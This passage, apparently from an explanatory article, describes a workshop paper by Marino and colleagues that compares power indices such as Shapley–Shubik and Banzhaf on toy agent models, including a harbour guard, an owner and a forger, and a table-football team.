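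One of their test cases is a process with two parallel tasks. Only one agent can do the first task, but either of two others can do the second. This fits the harbour if the first task is opening the gate, which only the guard can do, and the second is producing a deed he will accept, which either the owner or a skilled forger can do. The three can join a group in six possible orders. The guard completes the group in the four orders where he doesn't come first. If he comes first, whoever comes next completes it. The Shapley–Shubik scores are therefore 2/3 for the guard and 1/6 each for the owner and the forger. The Banzhaf scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

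If the guard learns to recognise forgeries, the forger's Shapley–Shubik score falls to 0, and the owner and the guard each have a score of 1/2. The owner's score has tripled, although her power to sell hasn't changed. Like empowerment, the score depends on the guard.

The four scores also give different results for physical ability. The researchers modelled one side in a game of table football, with four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers. On their "usability" index, which reflects how often a player could act, a defender scored 0.153 and an attacker 0.056. On the Shapley–Shubik index, a defender scored 0.052 and an attacker 0.224, because there were only two attackers and only they could score goals.

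Marino and colleagues admit in the workshop paper that treating institutional power as physical ability is a simplification, though a common one. Many computer systems equate permission to open a file with the power to open it. They suggest modelling institutional power in the same nets, as "symbolic causation" (the power to create symbols that other agents respond to), alongside enforcement. The calculation would then include the guard and the deed, but the forger can create such symbols too.
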